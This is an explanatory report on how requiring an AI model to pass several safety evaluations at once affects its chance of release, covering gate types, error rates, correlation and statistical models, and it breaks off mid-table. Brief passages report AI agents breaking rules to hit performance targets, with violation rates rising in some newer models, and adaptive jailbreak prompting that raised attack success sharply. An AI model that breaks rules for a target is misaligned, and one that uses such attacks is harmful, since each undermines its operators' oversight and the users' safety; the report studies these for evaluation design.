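# How requiring an AI system to pass several safety evaluations at once changes the chance of release

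## What a joint pass requirement is

A joint pass requirement is a rule that an AI model must pass every one of a set of safety evaluations before it is released. Developers usually run such evaluations to test whether the model helps with weapons, reveals personal data, encourages self-harm and so on. Regulators put joint pass requirements into standards, and developers put them into their own release procedures. A single failure stops the release, so each added test raises the chance of catching an unsafe model. It also raises the chance of holding back a safe one, because every test is sometimes wrong. The balance between these effects depends on how often models pass each evaluation and whether the same models tend to fail several of them.

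In this report, a *candidate* is a model, or one saved version of a model, proposed for release. An *evaluation* tests one safety property and ends in a *verdict* of pass or fail. A *gate* is the rule that combines several verdicts into one decision, either to clear the candidate for release or to hold it.

### From answers to a verdict

An evaluation begins with a list of items, usually questions or tasks. A person or a program judges the candidate's response to each item, the judgements add up to a score, and the evaluator compares the score with a threshold chosen beforehand.

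*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a Chinese national standard for generative AI services from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. In its reference method, the assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000. The bank covers 31 types of risk, including incitement of separatism, age discrimination and disclosure of trade secrets. An answer qualifies if it contains none of the 31, and the threshold for passing is 90% qualifying answers. A model with 912 qualifying answers out of 1,000 passes and one with 897 fails. A model with 999 gets the same verdict as one with 912, because the verdict does not show how far a score is from the threshold.

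The same assessment includes two refusal tests, each with at least 300 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of the questions it should answer. A model that refused everything would pass the first test and fail the second. The Chinese standard counts the model's output as compliant only if the assessor obtains every expected result, including some that concern paperwork and labelling.

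How an assessor chooses to divide questions into evaluations can affect whether a model passes. The 90% threshold applies to all 31 risk types pooled. Suppose the bank holds 2,000 questions, of which 50 concern one risk. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of those. A model that answered all 25 badly and everything else well would score 97.5% and pass. If the assessor had treated each risk type as a separate evaluation, the model would have failed one of the 31.

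### Three gates applied to the same results

A *pass-all gate* clears a candidate only if it passes every evaluation. An *r-of-k gate* clears a candidate that passes at least r of the k evaluations, so a pass-all gate is the case where r equals k. An *averaging rule* compares the mean score with a threshold, so a high score on one evaluation can offset a low score on another.

The invented table below has four candidates and four evaluations. Each score is the percentage of satisfactory responses, and the threshold is 90 throughout.

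| Candidate | Weapons | Self-harm | Privacy | Fraud | Passes | Mean | Pass-all | 3-of-4 | Average of at least 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93 | 92 | 91 | 94 | 4 | 92.5 | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| B | 99 | 98 | 97 | 84 | 3 | 94.5 | Hold | Clear | Clear |
| C | 92 | 91 | 93 | 72 | 3 | 87 | Hold | Clear | Hold |
| D | 99 | 98 | 88 | 87 | 2 | 93 | Hold | Hold | Clear |

Of the three candidates that pass the averaging rule, Candidate A has the lowest mean, but it is the only one that passes the pass-all gate. Candidate C shows a weakness of the r-of-k gate, which treats a score of 72 on fraud the same as an 84. Candidate D shows that averaging can hide failures, since its near-perfect scores on other evaluations outweigh the two it failed.

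Educational testers have argued for decades over the same choice between requiring a pass on every test and averaging the scores. Kaftandjieva (2004), in *Standard Setting*, a guide for language examiners, calls the first rule "conjunctive" and the second "compensatory". Her example of a conjunctive rule is the driving licence, which requires a learner both to know the law and to be able to drive, however good they are at one of them. She also reports that many specialists prefer averaging unless there are sound reasons against it, because a total score is usually more reliable than the scores that go into it, especially when these are highly correlated. There is such a reason in the case of the driving licence, because each part measures something a driver needs.

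*AILuminate* (2025) describes an AI safety benchmark that uses the averaging rule. The benchmark, from the organisation MLCommons, has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards. The overall grade depends on the percentage of violating responses across all hazards, and the top grade requires 0.1% or less, which allows 12 violations. If all 12 concerned the same hazard, the system would have a violation rate of 1.2% for that hazard, twelve times the overall limit, and would still earn the top overall grade. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, where readers could see the problem.

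A rule can also combine pass-or-fail checks with a score. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026), a paper on releases of AI agents, sets out a rule that requires a release to pass every mandatory check and also reach a minimum quality score. A high quality score therefore cannot compensate for an invalid signature or missing evidence.

An r-of-k gate is appropriate only when all k evaluations test the same requirement. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) analyses such gates on the assumption that each test is an imperfect indicator of that requirement. Excusing one failure then makes sense, because the test may be wrong. If the four columns of the table are four separate mandatory requirements, a 3-of-4 gate waives one of them. Pollanen therefore puts mandatory requirements in separate pass-all checks.

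### Passing is one thing, release another

The *joint pass rate* is the probability that a candidate passes all the evaluations. The *release rate* is the share of candidates that the developer releases. People easily confuse the two rates, which can differ when a gate is in use.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes the release procedure for a conversational marketing system, with 38 evaluation runs over more than 20 internal releases. The gate has five measures. One is a safety evaluation with a threshold of 95%, and the others cover things like response time and citing evidence. A build that meets all five thresholds goes forward. A build that scores below 70% of any threshold, which for safety means below 66.5%, is rejected automatically. Engineers review any build in between and decide whether it goes forward. A build that misses only the safety threshold,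 with a score of 94%, therefore fails the pass-all condition but goes to the engineers for review.

If 60 of 100 candidates pass every evaluation, the joint pass rate is 60%. If the engineers also let through 15 that narrowly failed, and the company drops 5 of the 60 for commercial reasons, the release rate is 70%. Retests widen the gap further, because a candidate that failed once may pass a few days later. The number of released models is therefore poor evidence of how demanding the evaluations were.

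### Acceptable candidates and the two errors

An *acceptable* candidate is one that truly meets the safety requirement. Pollanen stresses that acceptability is a property of the candidate, not of the tests, which detect it only imperfectly. The gate may therefore hold an acceptable candidate or clear an unacceptable one.

Each evaluation has its own *false-alarm rate*, the probability that it fails an acceptable candidate, and its own *miss rate*, the probability that it passes an unacceptable one. A pass-all gate holds an acceptable candidate after a single false alarm, and it lets an unacceptable one through only if every evaluation misses it.

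In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained small language models further on ordinary tasks, including multiple-choice science questions, and then gave them 1,840 harmful requests. The multiple-choice training led some of the models to answer these requests with a single character. Llama Guard, the automated judge, raised false alarms by marking many of these answers unsafe, though they were useless and contained nothing harmful.

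Misses often come from what an evaluation leaves out. The prompts in *AILuminate* represent naive users and users with a basic understanding of AI safety, not expert attackers. In an exploratory study for the same project, the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model under attack and raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A model can pass on the fixed prompts but fail against an attacker who adapts them, and that pass is a miss if the safety requirement covers expert attackers.

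Designers can reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. MLCommons built its automated judge to let as few violating answers as possible pass as safe, so it marks harmless answers as violations at a high rate. These errors in judging single answers lead to a wrong result for a candidate only when they push its score across the threshold.

Four evaluations may each test a different property: fraud, weapons, self-harm and privacy. A candidate that is dangerous only with respect to fraud will pass the other three about as often as an acceptable candidate would, and those passes will be correct. Only the fraud evaluation tests for its flaw. Four evaluations of four properties therefore give much less protection against any one flaw than four evaluations of the relevant property would.

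### The population behind a pass rate

A *pass rate* is the probability that a candidate from a specified pool passes a given evaluation. It depends on how many candidates in the pool are acceptable. Take an evaluation with a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, values that Pollanen uses for illustration. In a pool of 500 acceptable and 500 unacceptable candidates, 475 acceptable and 150 unacceptable candidates pass, so the pass rate is 62.5%. In a pool of 100 acceptable and 900 unacceptable candidates, 95 acceptable and 270 unacceptable candidates pass, so the pass rate is 36.5%. The evaluation has the same error rates in both pools, but 76% of the candidates that pass are acceptable in the first pool and only 26% in the second.

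Discussions of pass rates draw on at least three populations, often without naming them.

A fixed model can refuse a request in one run of an evaluation and grant it in the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how much chance affects word choice). For 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the response's label (refusal, partial help or compliance) changed at least once. Most of these changes cancel out across hundreds of prompts, so the verdict on the whole evaluation is unstable only when the score is close to the threshold. A fixed model's pass rate over repeated evaluations is therefore usually near 0 or near 1.

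The model must also stay the same throughout the evaluations. *Silent Updates* (2026), a survey of nine AI providers, describes a Google service where a Gemini model's auto-updated name always refers to the latest stable version. Someone who repeats an evaluation under such a name may be testing two different models.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, and a sweep is a batch of training runs with different settings. Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran a sweep with four base models, five datasets, four settings and five passes through the data, which produced 400 checkpoints. Safety generally worsened during the first two passes and improved later, so the pass rate of an early batch would differ from that of a late one. Random variation in training also makes checkpoints differ. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an extreme case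 in which models trained on the same data with the same settings, but different random seeds, had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. Still, checkpoints from one sweep have much in common, so 400 of them provide less information than 400 unrelated models would.

The pass rate across **successive versions over months or years** does not necessarily rise. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares nine pairs of older and newer models on the same 40 scenarios, in which an agent can reach its performance target by breaking a rule. The rate of serious violations fell in five pairs and rose in four. Only two of the changes were clearly larger than chance, and both were increases: from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. If the limit were 20%, GPT-5.1 would pass and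 GPT-5.5 would fail. Comparing only two versions may also miss changes between them. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of the security of AI-written code, three model families improved from their first version to their newest but got worse in between.

The correlation between evaluations, meaning their tendency to agree, also depends on the population. Suppose the earlier pool of 500 acceptable and 500 unacceptable candidates takes a second evaluation with the same error rates as the first, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's. A candidate that passed the first evaluation passes the second about 79% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the whole pool, because most candidates that passed the first are acceptable. In a pool of only acceptable candidates, the figure is 95% whether or not a candidate passed the first evaluation, so there is no correlation. Successive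 versions from many developers may differ widely in quality, checkpoints from one sweep probably differ less, and repeated runs of one fixed model don't differ at all, so a correlation measured in one of these populations is a poor guide to the others.

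## How pass rates and correlation set the joint pass rate

### When evaluations are independent

Two evaluations are *independent* in a pool of candidates if candidates that pass one are just as likely to pass the other as candidates that fail it. The joint pass rate is then the product of the individual pass rates. If 95% of candidates pass each of two independent evaluations, 90.25% pass both. With ten independent evaluations at the same pass rate, 59.9% pass all ten. Requiring a pass on every evaluation would therefore block about 40% of candidates, even though each evaluation alone fails only 5%.

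If k independent evaluations each have a pass rate of p, the joint pass rate is p to the power k. The pass rate each evaluation needs is therefore the k-th root of the target joint rate. For a joint rate of 90% over ten evaluations, each must pass 98.95% of candidates, or fail about one in 95.

| Evaluations | Joint rate if each passes 99% | If each passes 95% | If each passes 90% | Pass rate needed on each for a joint rate of 90% |
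|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 90.00% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 90.3% | 81.0% | 94.87% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 77.4% | 59.0% | 97.91% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 59.9% | 34.9% | 98.95% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 35.8% | 12.2% | 99.47% |

The last column shows the share of candidates that would have to pass an evaluation, not the score needed to pass it. An evaluation may require only 90% satisfactory answers, but 98.95% of candidates would have to reach that threshold.

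When pass rates differ, the lowest one affects the joint pass rate most. Four independent evaluations with pass rates of 99%, 97%, 90% and 80% have a joint pass rate of 69.1%. If better training raised the lowest rate from 80% to 90%, the joint rate would rise to 77.8%. Increasing the highest from 99% to 100% would raise it only to 69.8%.

Drug regulators use the same arithmetic for clinical trials, which often measure several outcomes, or endpoints, such as deaths and strokes. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) uses the example of a drug that has no effect, with a 2.5% chance that each endpoint wrongly shows a benefit. The chance of at least one false result is about 5% with two independent endpoints (1 − 0.975 × 0.975) and about 22% with ten. Likewise, a pass-all gate with ten independent evaluations, each with a false-alarm rate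 of 2.5%, would hold back about 22% of acceptable candidates. According to the guidance, the chance of a false result may rise less with added endpoints if the endpoints are correlated.

That example concerns trials where success on any one endpoint is enough. For some drugs, the FDA instead requires an effect on each of two "co-primary" endpoints, which is a pass-all gate. This makes a mistaken approval less likely, but a trial may miss a real benefit more often. Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect on each endpoint. If the two results are independent, it has an 81% chance of detecting both effects.

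### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

Safety evaluations are rarely independent, but their individual pass rates still limit the joint pass rate. Suppose 100 candidates take ten evaluations, and each evaluation fails five of them. If no candidate fails more than once, the 50 failures fall on 50 different candidates, and the joint pass rate is 50%, the lowest possible. If the same five candidates fail all ten evaluations, the joint pass rate is 95%, the highest possible. The 59.9% from the product rule is one value in that range.

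The general rule has the same two parts. The joint pass rate cannot be higher than the smallest pass rate, because a candidate that passes everything has passed the hardest evaluation. It also cannot be lower than 100% minus the sum of the failure rates. In symbols, the lower limit is

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)),

and the upper limit is the smallest of the p's. Statisticians call these the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, apply them to chains of AI agents in which every agent has to do its part correctly. They prove that some pattern of dependence reaches each limit, so nobody can narrow the range without further information.

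The lower limit is often useless. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that it is zero whenever the average pass rate across k evaluations is at most 1 − 1/k. If four evaluations each have a pass rate of 75%, there might be no candidate that passes all four. The same is true of ten evaluations at 90% or twenty at 95%.

When failures are rare, the lowest possible joint pass rate is close to the product of the individual pass rates. Ten evaluations with pass rates of 99% each have a joint pass rate between 90% and 99%, and independence gives 90.4%. Independent failures this rare seldom occur in the same candidate, so the joint rate is only slightly lower if they never do. A developer with high pass rates can treat the product as close to the worst case. To guarantee a joint rate of 90% over ten evaluations under any dependence, each needs a pass rate of 99%, only slightly more than the 98.95%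 needed if they are independent. At 80% each, the joint rate can be anywhere from 0% to 80%, and the product is 10.7%.

### The covariance of two verdicts

For two evaluations there is an exact formula for the difference between the joint pass rate and the product. Write each verdict as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The two numbers multiplied together give 1 only if the candidate passes both, so the average of that product over all candidates is the joint pass rate. The *covariance* of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here that is the joint pass rate minus p₁ × p₂, and so

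joint pass rate = p₁ × p₂ + covariance of the verdicts.

The invented table below has three pools of 100 candidates. In each pool, 90 candidates pass evaluation A and 90 pass evaluation B.

| Pool | Pass both | Pass only A | Pass only B | Fail both | Covariance | Phi coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Positively dependent | 86 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
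| Negatively dependent | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.11 |

Positive dependence raises the share of candidates that pass both evaluations, and negative dependence lowers it. In the positively dependent pool, five more candidates pass both and five more fail both than under independence. There are still 20 failures in total, but they fall on 14 candidates instead of 19. The same arithmetic applies to acceptable and unacceptable candidates, so positive dependence among unacceptable ones also means that more of them pass both.

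The last column gives the *phi coefficient*, which is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros. Multiplying it by the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂) gives the covariance. When both pass rates are 90%, that factor is 0.09, so a phi of 0.5 adds 4.5 percentage points to the joint pass rate. When both are 99%, the factor is 0.0099, so even a perfect correlation adds less than one point.

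Phi can also be modest when every candidate that fails one evaluation fails the other. Suppose 95% of candidates pass one evaluation and 80% pass another, and every candidate that fails the easier one also fails the harder one. The joint pass rate is then 80%, the highest these two pass rates allow, but phi is only 0.46 because the pass rates differ.

### Three or more evaluations

With more than two evaluations, the pass rate of each and the correlation of every pair are not enough to determine the joint pass rate. For example, candidates might fall into four equal groups, where the first passes only evaluations A and B, the second only A and C, the third only B and C, and the fourth none. Half the candidates pass each evaluation and a quarter pass each pair, so every pair is uncorrelated. No candidate passes all three, but 12.5% would if the three evaluations were independent.

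Bhardwaj and colleagues construct a less artificial case in which two pools of candidates take three tests. In both pools, 60% pass each test and 46.5% pass both tests in any given pair, but the share passing all three differs between the pools.

| Tests passed | First pool | Second pool |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Exactly two | 21.9% | 40.4% |
| Exactly one | 18.5% | 0% |
| None | 20.4% | 26.5% |

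Both joint rates are well above 21.6%, the product of the pass rates. Still, a developer who knew only the pass rates and the pairwise overlaps could misestimate the joint rate by six percentage points or more, since a third pool with the same pairwise figures could have a joint rate as high as 46.5%. The developer can avoid this error by counting the candidates that pass every evaluation, which is easy if all the candidates took all the evaluations.

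The covariance formula extends to three evaluations, A, B and C, by treating "passes both B and C" as a single verdict. The joint pass rate equals the product of the three pass rates, plus A's pass rate times the covariance of B with C, plus the covariance of A with the combined verdict. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the version for any number of evaluations, which repeats this step.

The joint pass rate is A's pass rate, times B's pass rate among candidates that passed A, times C's pass rate among candidates that passed both, and so on through the remaining evaluations. If passing the earlier evaluations always makes passing the next one more likely, every factor after the first is larger than that evaluation's overall pass rate, so the joint rate is higher than the product of the individual pass rates. If passing the earlier evaluations always makes passing the next one less likely, the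 joint rate is lower than that product.

### Evaluations that pull in opposite directions

Negative dependence occurs when the behaviour that helps a model pass one evaluation makes it fail another. For example, a model that is very quick to refuse does well on an evaluation that rewards refusing harmful requests and badly on one that penalises refusing harmless requests. The Chinese standard includes both kinds of test.

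Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, accounting for differences in how hard and how informative the items were. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and abilities on the two correlated at 0.89 across 134 models. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests, and abilities on it correlated with those on the other two at between −0.67 and −0.77.

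These correlations are between estimated abilities rather than verdicts, so how much they affect which models pass every evaluation depends on the thresholds. If both thresholds are so lenient that nearly every model passes each evaluation, the joint pass rate stays close to 100%. With strict thresholds, the conflict can prevent many candidates from passing both. In the invented pool below, 60 of 100 candidates pass each evaluation.

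| | Answers enough harmless requests | Refuses too many harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses enough harmful requests | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Answers too many harmful requests | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

With pass rates of 60% each, independence would give a joint pass rate of 36%, but only 30% pass both. The covariance is −0.06 and phi is −0.25. Had the pass rates been 95% each, conflict between the evaluations could have lowered the joint rate by at most 0.25 percentage points, from 90.25% under independence to the minimum possible 90%.

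A model can meet both requirements even though the joint pass rate here is low, because one that is better at telling harmful from harmless requests can pass both kinds of test. The correlation is negative because the models in this pool differ mainly in how readily they refuse. It could be positive in a pool where the models differed more in how well they distinguish the requests.

### Where positive correlation comes from

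Evaluations that share no questions can still have correlated verdicts, because a good candidate tends to do well on all of them, as in the earlier pool of acceptable and unacceptable candidates.

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies a test of simulators written by language models. One simulates a cart that may hit a wall, and the developer accepts the simulator if it reproduces a sample of random runs. If a share r of runs hits the wall, the probability that N independent runs all miss it is exactly (1 − r)^N. The same formula applies to a fixed model that misbehaves in 1% of its runs, so the probability that 100 independent runs are all clean is 36.6%.

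Suppose instead that half of a large group of models never misbehave and the other half misbehave in 2% of runs, so the average is still 1%. A model from the first half is certain to have 100 clean runs and a model from the second half has a 13.3% chance, so a model picked at random has a 56.6% chance. Each model's runs are independent of each other. But if we don't know which half a model is from, a clean run makes it more likely that the model never misbehaves, and so that its next run will be clean too.

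The product rule also understates the joint pass rate across whole evaluations when some candidates are stronger than others on all of them. Suppose half the candidates have a 99% chance of passing each of five evaluations, and the other half have a 60% chance. Each evaluation then has a pass rate of 79.5%, so the product rule gives 0.795⁵, or 31.8%. But a strong candidate passes all five with probability 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, and a weak one with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. The joint pass rate is the average of the two, 51.4%.

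The product rule underestimates the joint pass rate by almost 20 percentage points here, even though the correlation between any two verdicts is fairly weak (phi = 0.23). With 20 evaluations instead of five, the product would be 1.0% and the true joint rate 40.9%. Nearly all the candidates that pass would be strong ones, a group the product rule does not account for.

Suppose each candidate has its own probability q of passing an evaluation, that q is the same for all k evaluations, and that the verdicts are independent for any given candidate. The joint pass rate is then the average of qᵏ over the candidates. The product rule instead averages q first and then raises the result to the power k, which gives a smaller number unless every candidate has the same q. For two evaluations, the difference is the variance of q, which equals the covariance of the verdicts and measures how much candidates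 differ.

Pollanen uses this form to prove that if candidates must pass every evaluation, adding evaluations eventually rejects nearly all acceptable candidates. As long as each candidate has some chance of failing each evaluation, however small, its chance of passing all k of them, qᵏ, shrinks towards zero as k rises. When a candidate's chance of passing differs between evaluations, the joint pass rate is the average of q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ instead. This also covers the conflict over refusals, where candidates with a high q₁ tend to have a low q₂.

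Besides differences in quality, shared questions or a shared automated judge can make evaluations correlated. If the judge raises false alarms, as Llama Guard did in a study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, every evaluation that uses it is liable to wrongly fail the same candidates. In such cases, even the verdicts on one fixed model may not be independent.

### A measured example from psychology

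Psychologists face the same problem when they give a child several tests and look for low scores. Cook, Iverson and Karr (2025), in *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery*, counted the low scores of 1,269 healthy children and teenagers on five tests of memory, attention, processing speed and similar abilities. If passing means scoring above the 5th percentile, about 95% would be expected to pass each test. If the results were independent, 77.4% would be expected to pass all five, but 84.1% did.

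Correlation explains only part of the difference. Cook and colleagues had excluded children with conditions that might affect their performance, so low scores were rarer than the percentiles suggest. Their counts imply an average of 0.189 low scores per child at this cut-off, or 3.8% per test. The product of the pass rates is then 82.5%, so correlation accounts for only 1.6 points of the difference. The table shows the same calculation for each of their cut-offs.

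| A score is low if at or below the | Average pass rate per test | Lower limit | Product | Measured share with no low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 77.2% | 0% | 27.4% | 37.6% |
| 16th percentile | 86.3% | 31.6% | 47.9% | 54.9% |
| 9th percentile | 92.4% | 62.0% | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| 5th percentile | 96.2% | 81.1% | 82.5% | 84.1% |
| 2nd percentile | 98.4% | 92.2% | 92.4% | 92.9% |

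The measured share is above the product in every row, as one would expect if able children tend to do well on all five tests. The difference is about ten points at the most demanding cut-off and half a point at the most lenient. (The product column assumes that all five tests have the average pass rate. If their rates differ, the true product is slightly lower and the effect of correlation slightly larger.)

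The results also give some direct evidence that differences in quality cause the correlation. Cook and colleagues grouped the children by their scores on separate tests of vocabulary and reading. In the lowest group, 23.9% had no score at or below the 25th percentile, compared with 48.1% in the highest. Multiplying the separate pass rates would give only about 15.6% and 40.3%, so scores were still correlated among children in the same group, who were not all alike. Verbal ability therefore accounts for only part of the correlation. Sorting AI models by a single measure of quality may also leave some correlation within each group.

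### How many acceptable candidates pass everything

So far the pools have mostly mixed good and bad candidates. Retention, the share of acceptable candidates that the gate clears, depends on how often acceptable candidates pass each evaluation and whether their false alarms coincide. If each of 12 evaluations wrongly fails 5% of acceptable candidates, and these false alarms are independent, about 54% of acceptable candidates pass all 12.

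Pollanen calculates how correlation would change the share of acceptable candidates that pass all 12 tests, using a model in which one hidden factor affects a candidate's results on every test. The strength of this effect is measured by the *latent correlation*, which is the correlation between the continuous scores assumed to lie behind the pass-or-fail results. The share rises to 62% at a latent correlation of 0.2 and to 69% at 0.4. With 20 tests, it is 36% if the results are independent and 56% at a latent correlation of 0.3.

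Correlation therefore lets many more acceptable candidates through, but requiring a pass on every test still holds back a large share of them. With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.4, this requirement holds back almost a third, even though each test alone would hold back one in twenty.

These figures are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured on real gates, and it is easy to use the wrong correlation in the calculation. Pollanen warns that the latent correlation differs from both the correlation between benchmark percentages and the correlation between pass or fail verdicts. For example, if half the candidates pass each of two tests, a latent correlation of 0.4 corresponds to a correlation between verdicts (phi) of 0.26. The latent correlation also has to be estimated from acceptable candidates alone, not from a pool that includes unacceptable ones.

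### The effect of one more evaluation

Adding another evaluation multiplies the joint pass rate by the new evaluation's pass rate among candidates that passed all the others. Its pass rate across the whole pool can be a poor substitute, as the pool of strong and weak candidates described above shows. The following figures start with 1,000 candidates, half of them strong.

| Evaluation | Candidates still passing everything | Pass rate among those that passed the earlier ones | Strong candidates among those remaining |
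|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 795 | 79.5% | 62.3% |
| 2nd | 670 | 84.3% | 73.1% |
| 3rd | 593 | 88.5% | 81.8% |
| 4th | 545 | 91.9% | 88.1% |
| 5th | 514 | 94.4% | 92.4% |

Each evaluation has a pass rate of 79.5% in the full pool, so it would remove 20.5% of candidates if used alone. The fifth evaluation removes only 5.6% of the remaining candidates, because most weak candidates have already failed an earlier evaluation and the strong ones rarely fail.

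Pollanen's calculations show the same pattern among acceptable candidates. At a latent correlation of 0.2, 62.1% of them pass 12 tests and 60.2% pass 13, so about 97% of those that passed the first 12 would also pass the 13th. If the tests were independent, that share would be 95%, however many tests came before. At a latent correlation of 0.3, each added test removes about 1.8% of the remaining acceptable candidates between 20 and 25 tests, and about 0.8% between 74 and 80.

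An evaluation that barely lowers the joint pass rate isn't necessarily worth adding. An exact copy of an existing evaluation, with the same questions and the same recorded answers, would fail no further candidates, acceptable or not. An evaluation that conflicts with the existing ones fails a larger share of the candidates that passed them than its overall pass rate suggests. In the invented refusal example, 60% of all candidates answered enough harmless requests, but only half of those that had passed the test on harmful requests did so. To measure this effect before adopting a new evaluation, the developer has to run it on candidates that have passed all the others.

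## Statistical models of the joint pass rate

A developer who has run every evaluation on every candidate can count how many passed them all. A developer who lacks such data, or who wants to predict the effect of a longer list of evaluations, needs a statistical model. Each such model calculates the joint pass rate from the individual pass rates and some measure of dependence between the evaluation results, and requires an assumption about patterns of failure that nobody has observed.

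### Independent evaluations with unequal pass rates

The simplest model uses only the pass rate of each evaluation and assumes that the results are independent. The number of evaluations a candidate passes then follows the *Poisson-binomial distribution*. The survey *The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019) traces it to Poisson, who extended the binomial model to trials with unequal chances of success.

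To find the probability of exactly r passes, take each possible set of r evaluations, multiply their pass rates by the failure rates of all the others, and add up the results. If r equals k, there is only one set, and the formula reduces to the product rule. With the earlier pass rates of 99%, 97%, 90% and 80%, a candidate has a 69.1% chance of passing all four evaluations, a 27.8% chance of passing exactly three, and a 3.1% chance of passing two or fewer. A 3-of-4 gate would therefore clear 96.9% of candidates.

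A system can pass exactly ten of twenty evaluations in 184,756 ways, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in Future Event Counts at Interim Analyses of Time-to-Event Trials* (2026) notes that listing every such combination soon becomes unmanageable. A recursive method avoids this by adding one evaluation at a time. After each addition, the probability of r passes is the added evaluation's pass rate times the previous probability of r − 1 passes, plus its failure rate times the previous probability of r passes.

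The model fails when verdicts are correlated, which can show up in the pass counts. *RankSEG* (2022), a paper on segmentation, gives the variance of the count under independence as the sum of p(1 − p) over the evaluations, where p is the chance of passing each one. In the example, this is 0.289. Correlation adds twice the covariance of every pair of verdicts. If the counts of real candidates vary much more than the formula predicts, the verdicts are positively correlated on average, and the product rule probably underestimates the chance of passing every evaluation.

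### The beta-binomial model

The *beta-binomial* model assumes that q, a candidate's own probability of passing any one evaluation, follows a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The mean pass rate is α/(α + β), and the phi coefficient between any two verdicts is 1/(α + β + 1). The developer therefore supplies one pass rate and one correlation. The joint pass rate, which is the average of qᵏ, is then

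α/(α+β) × (α+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (α+k−1)/(α+β+k−1).

Suppose the mean pass rate is 95% and the correlation between verdicts is 0.1. Then α + β + 1 = 10, so α + β = 9, which gives α = 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 and β = 0.45. With these values, one can calculate the joint pass rate for ten evaluations by hand.

| Evaluation | Factor | Value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8.55/9 | 0.9500 | 0.950 |
| 2nd | 9.55/10 | 0.9550 | 0.907 |
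| 3rd | 10.55/11 | 0.9591 | 0.870 |
| 4th | 11.55/12 | 0.9625 | 0.838 |
| 5th | 12.55/13 | 0.9654 | 0.809 |
| 6th | 13.55/14 | 0.9679 | 0.783 |
| 7th | 14.55/15 | 0.9700 | 0.759 |
| 8th | 15.55/16 | 0.9719 | 0.738 |
| 9th | 16.55/17 | 0.9735 | 0.718 |
| 10th | 17.55/18 | 0.9750 | 0.700 |

The joint pass rate is about 70%, compared with 59.9% under independence. The factors rise from 95% to 97.5% as weaker candidates drop out.

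The beta-binomial model gives every evaluation the same pass rate and every pair of evaluations the same correlation, which cannot be negative. It also assumes that candidates' chances of passing follow a beta distribution, which can cause large errors. In the earlier pool of strong and weak candidates, the pass rate was 79.5%, phi was 0.23, and 51.4% of candidates passed all five evaluations. With the same pass rate and phi, the model gives 47%. For 20 evaluations it gives 23%, while the true figure is 40.9%. Half of that pool had a 99% chance of passing each evaluation, but the beta distribution puts far fewer candidates so close to certainty. These are nearly the only candidates that pass every evaluation on a long list, and the mean pass rate and correlation don't determine how many of them there are.

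### The Gaussian one-factor model

Pollanen starts instead from a continuous score that nobody observes. A candidate's score on one evaluation is

S = √ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × ε.

Here θ is a trait of the candidate that affects all its scores, and ε is noise that differs between evaluations. Both follow the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any two of a candidate's scores have correlation ρ, called the latent correlation, because they share θ. The candidate passes an evaluation if its score S is above a threshold c. Since S also follows the standard normal distribution, the pass rate determines c. For example, a 95% pass rate corresponds to a threshold of −1.645.

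A candidate with a given θ passes one evaluation with probability

π(θ) = Φ((√ρ × θ − c)/√(1 − ρ)),

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x and has nothing to do with the phi coefficient. Once θ is fixed, only the independent noise is left, so the candidate passes all k evaluations with probability π(θ)ᵏ. The joint pass rate is the average over all candidates,

∫ π(θ)ᵏ f(θ) dθ,

where f is the height of the bell curve. If the evaluations have different pass rates, each has its own threshold, and the product of the separate π's replaces π(θ)ᵏ. The integral has only one dimension however many evaluations there are, so a spreadsheet can approximate it.

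For 12 evaluations with a pass rate of 95% and a latent correlation of 0.2, the calculation looks like this at four values of θ.

| θ | Chance of passing one evaluation | Chance of passing all 12 |
|---|---|---|
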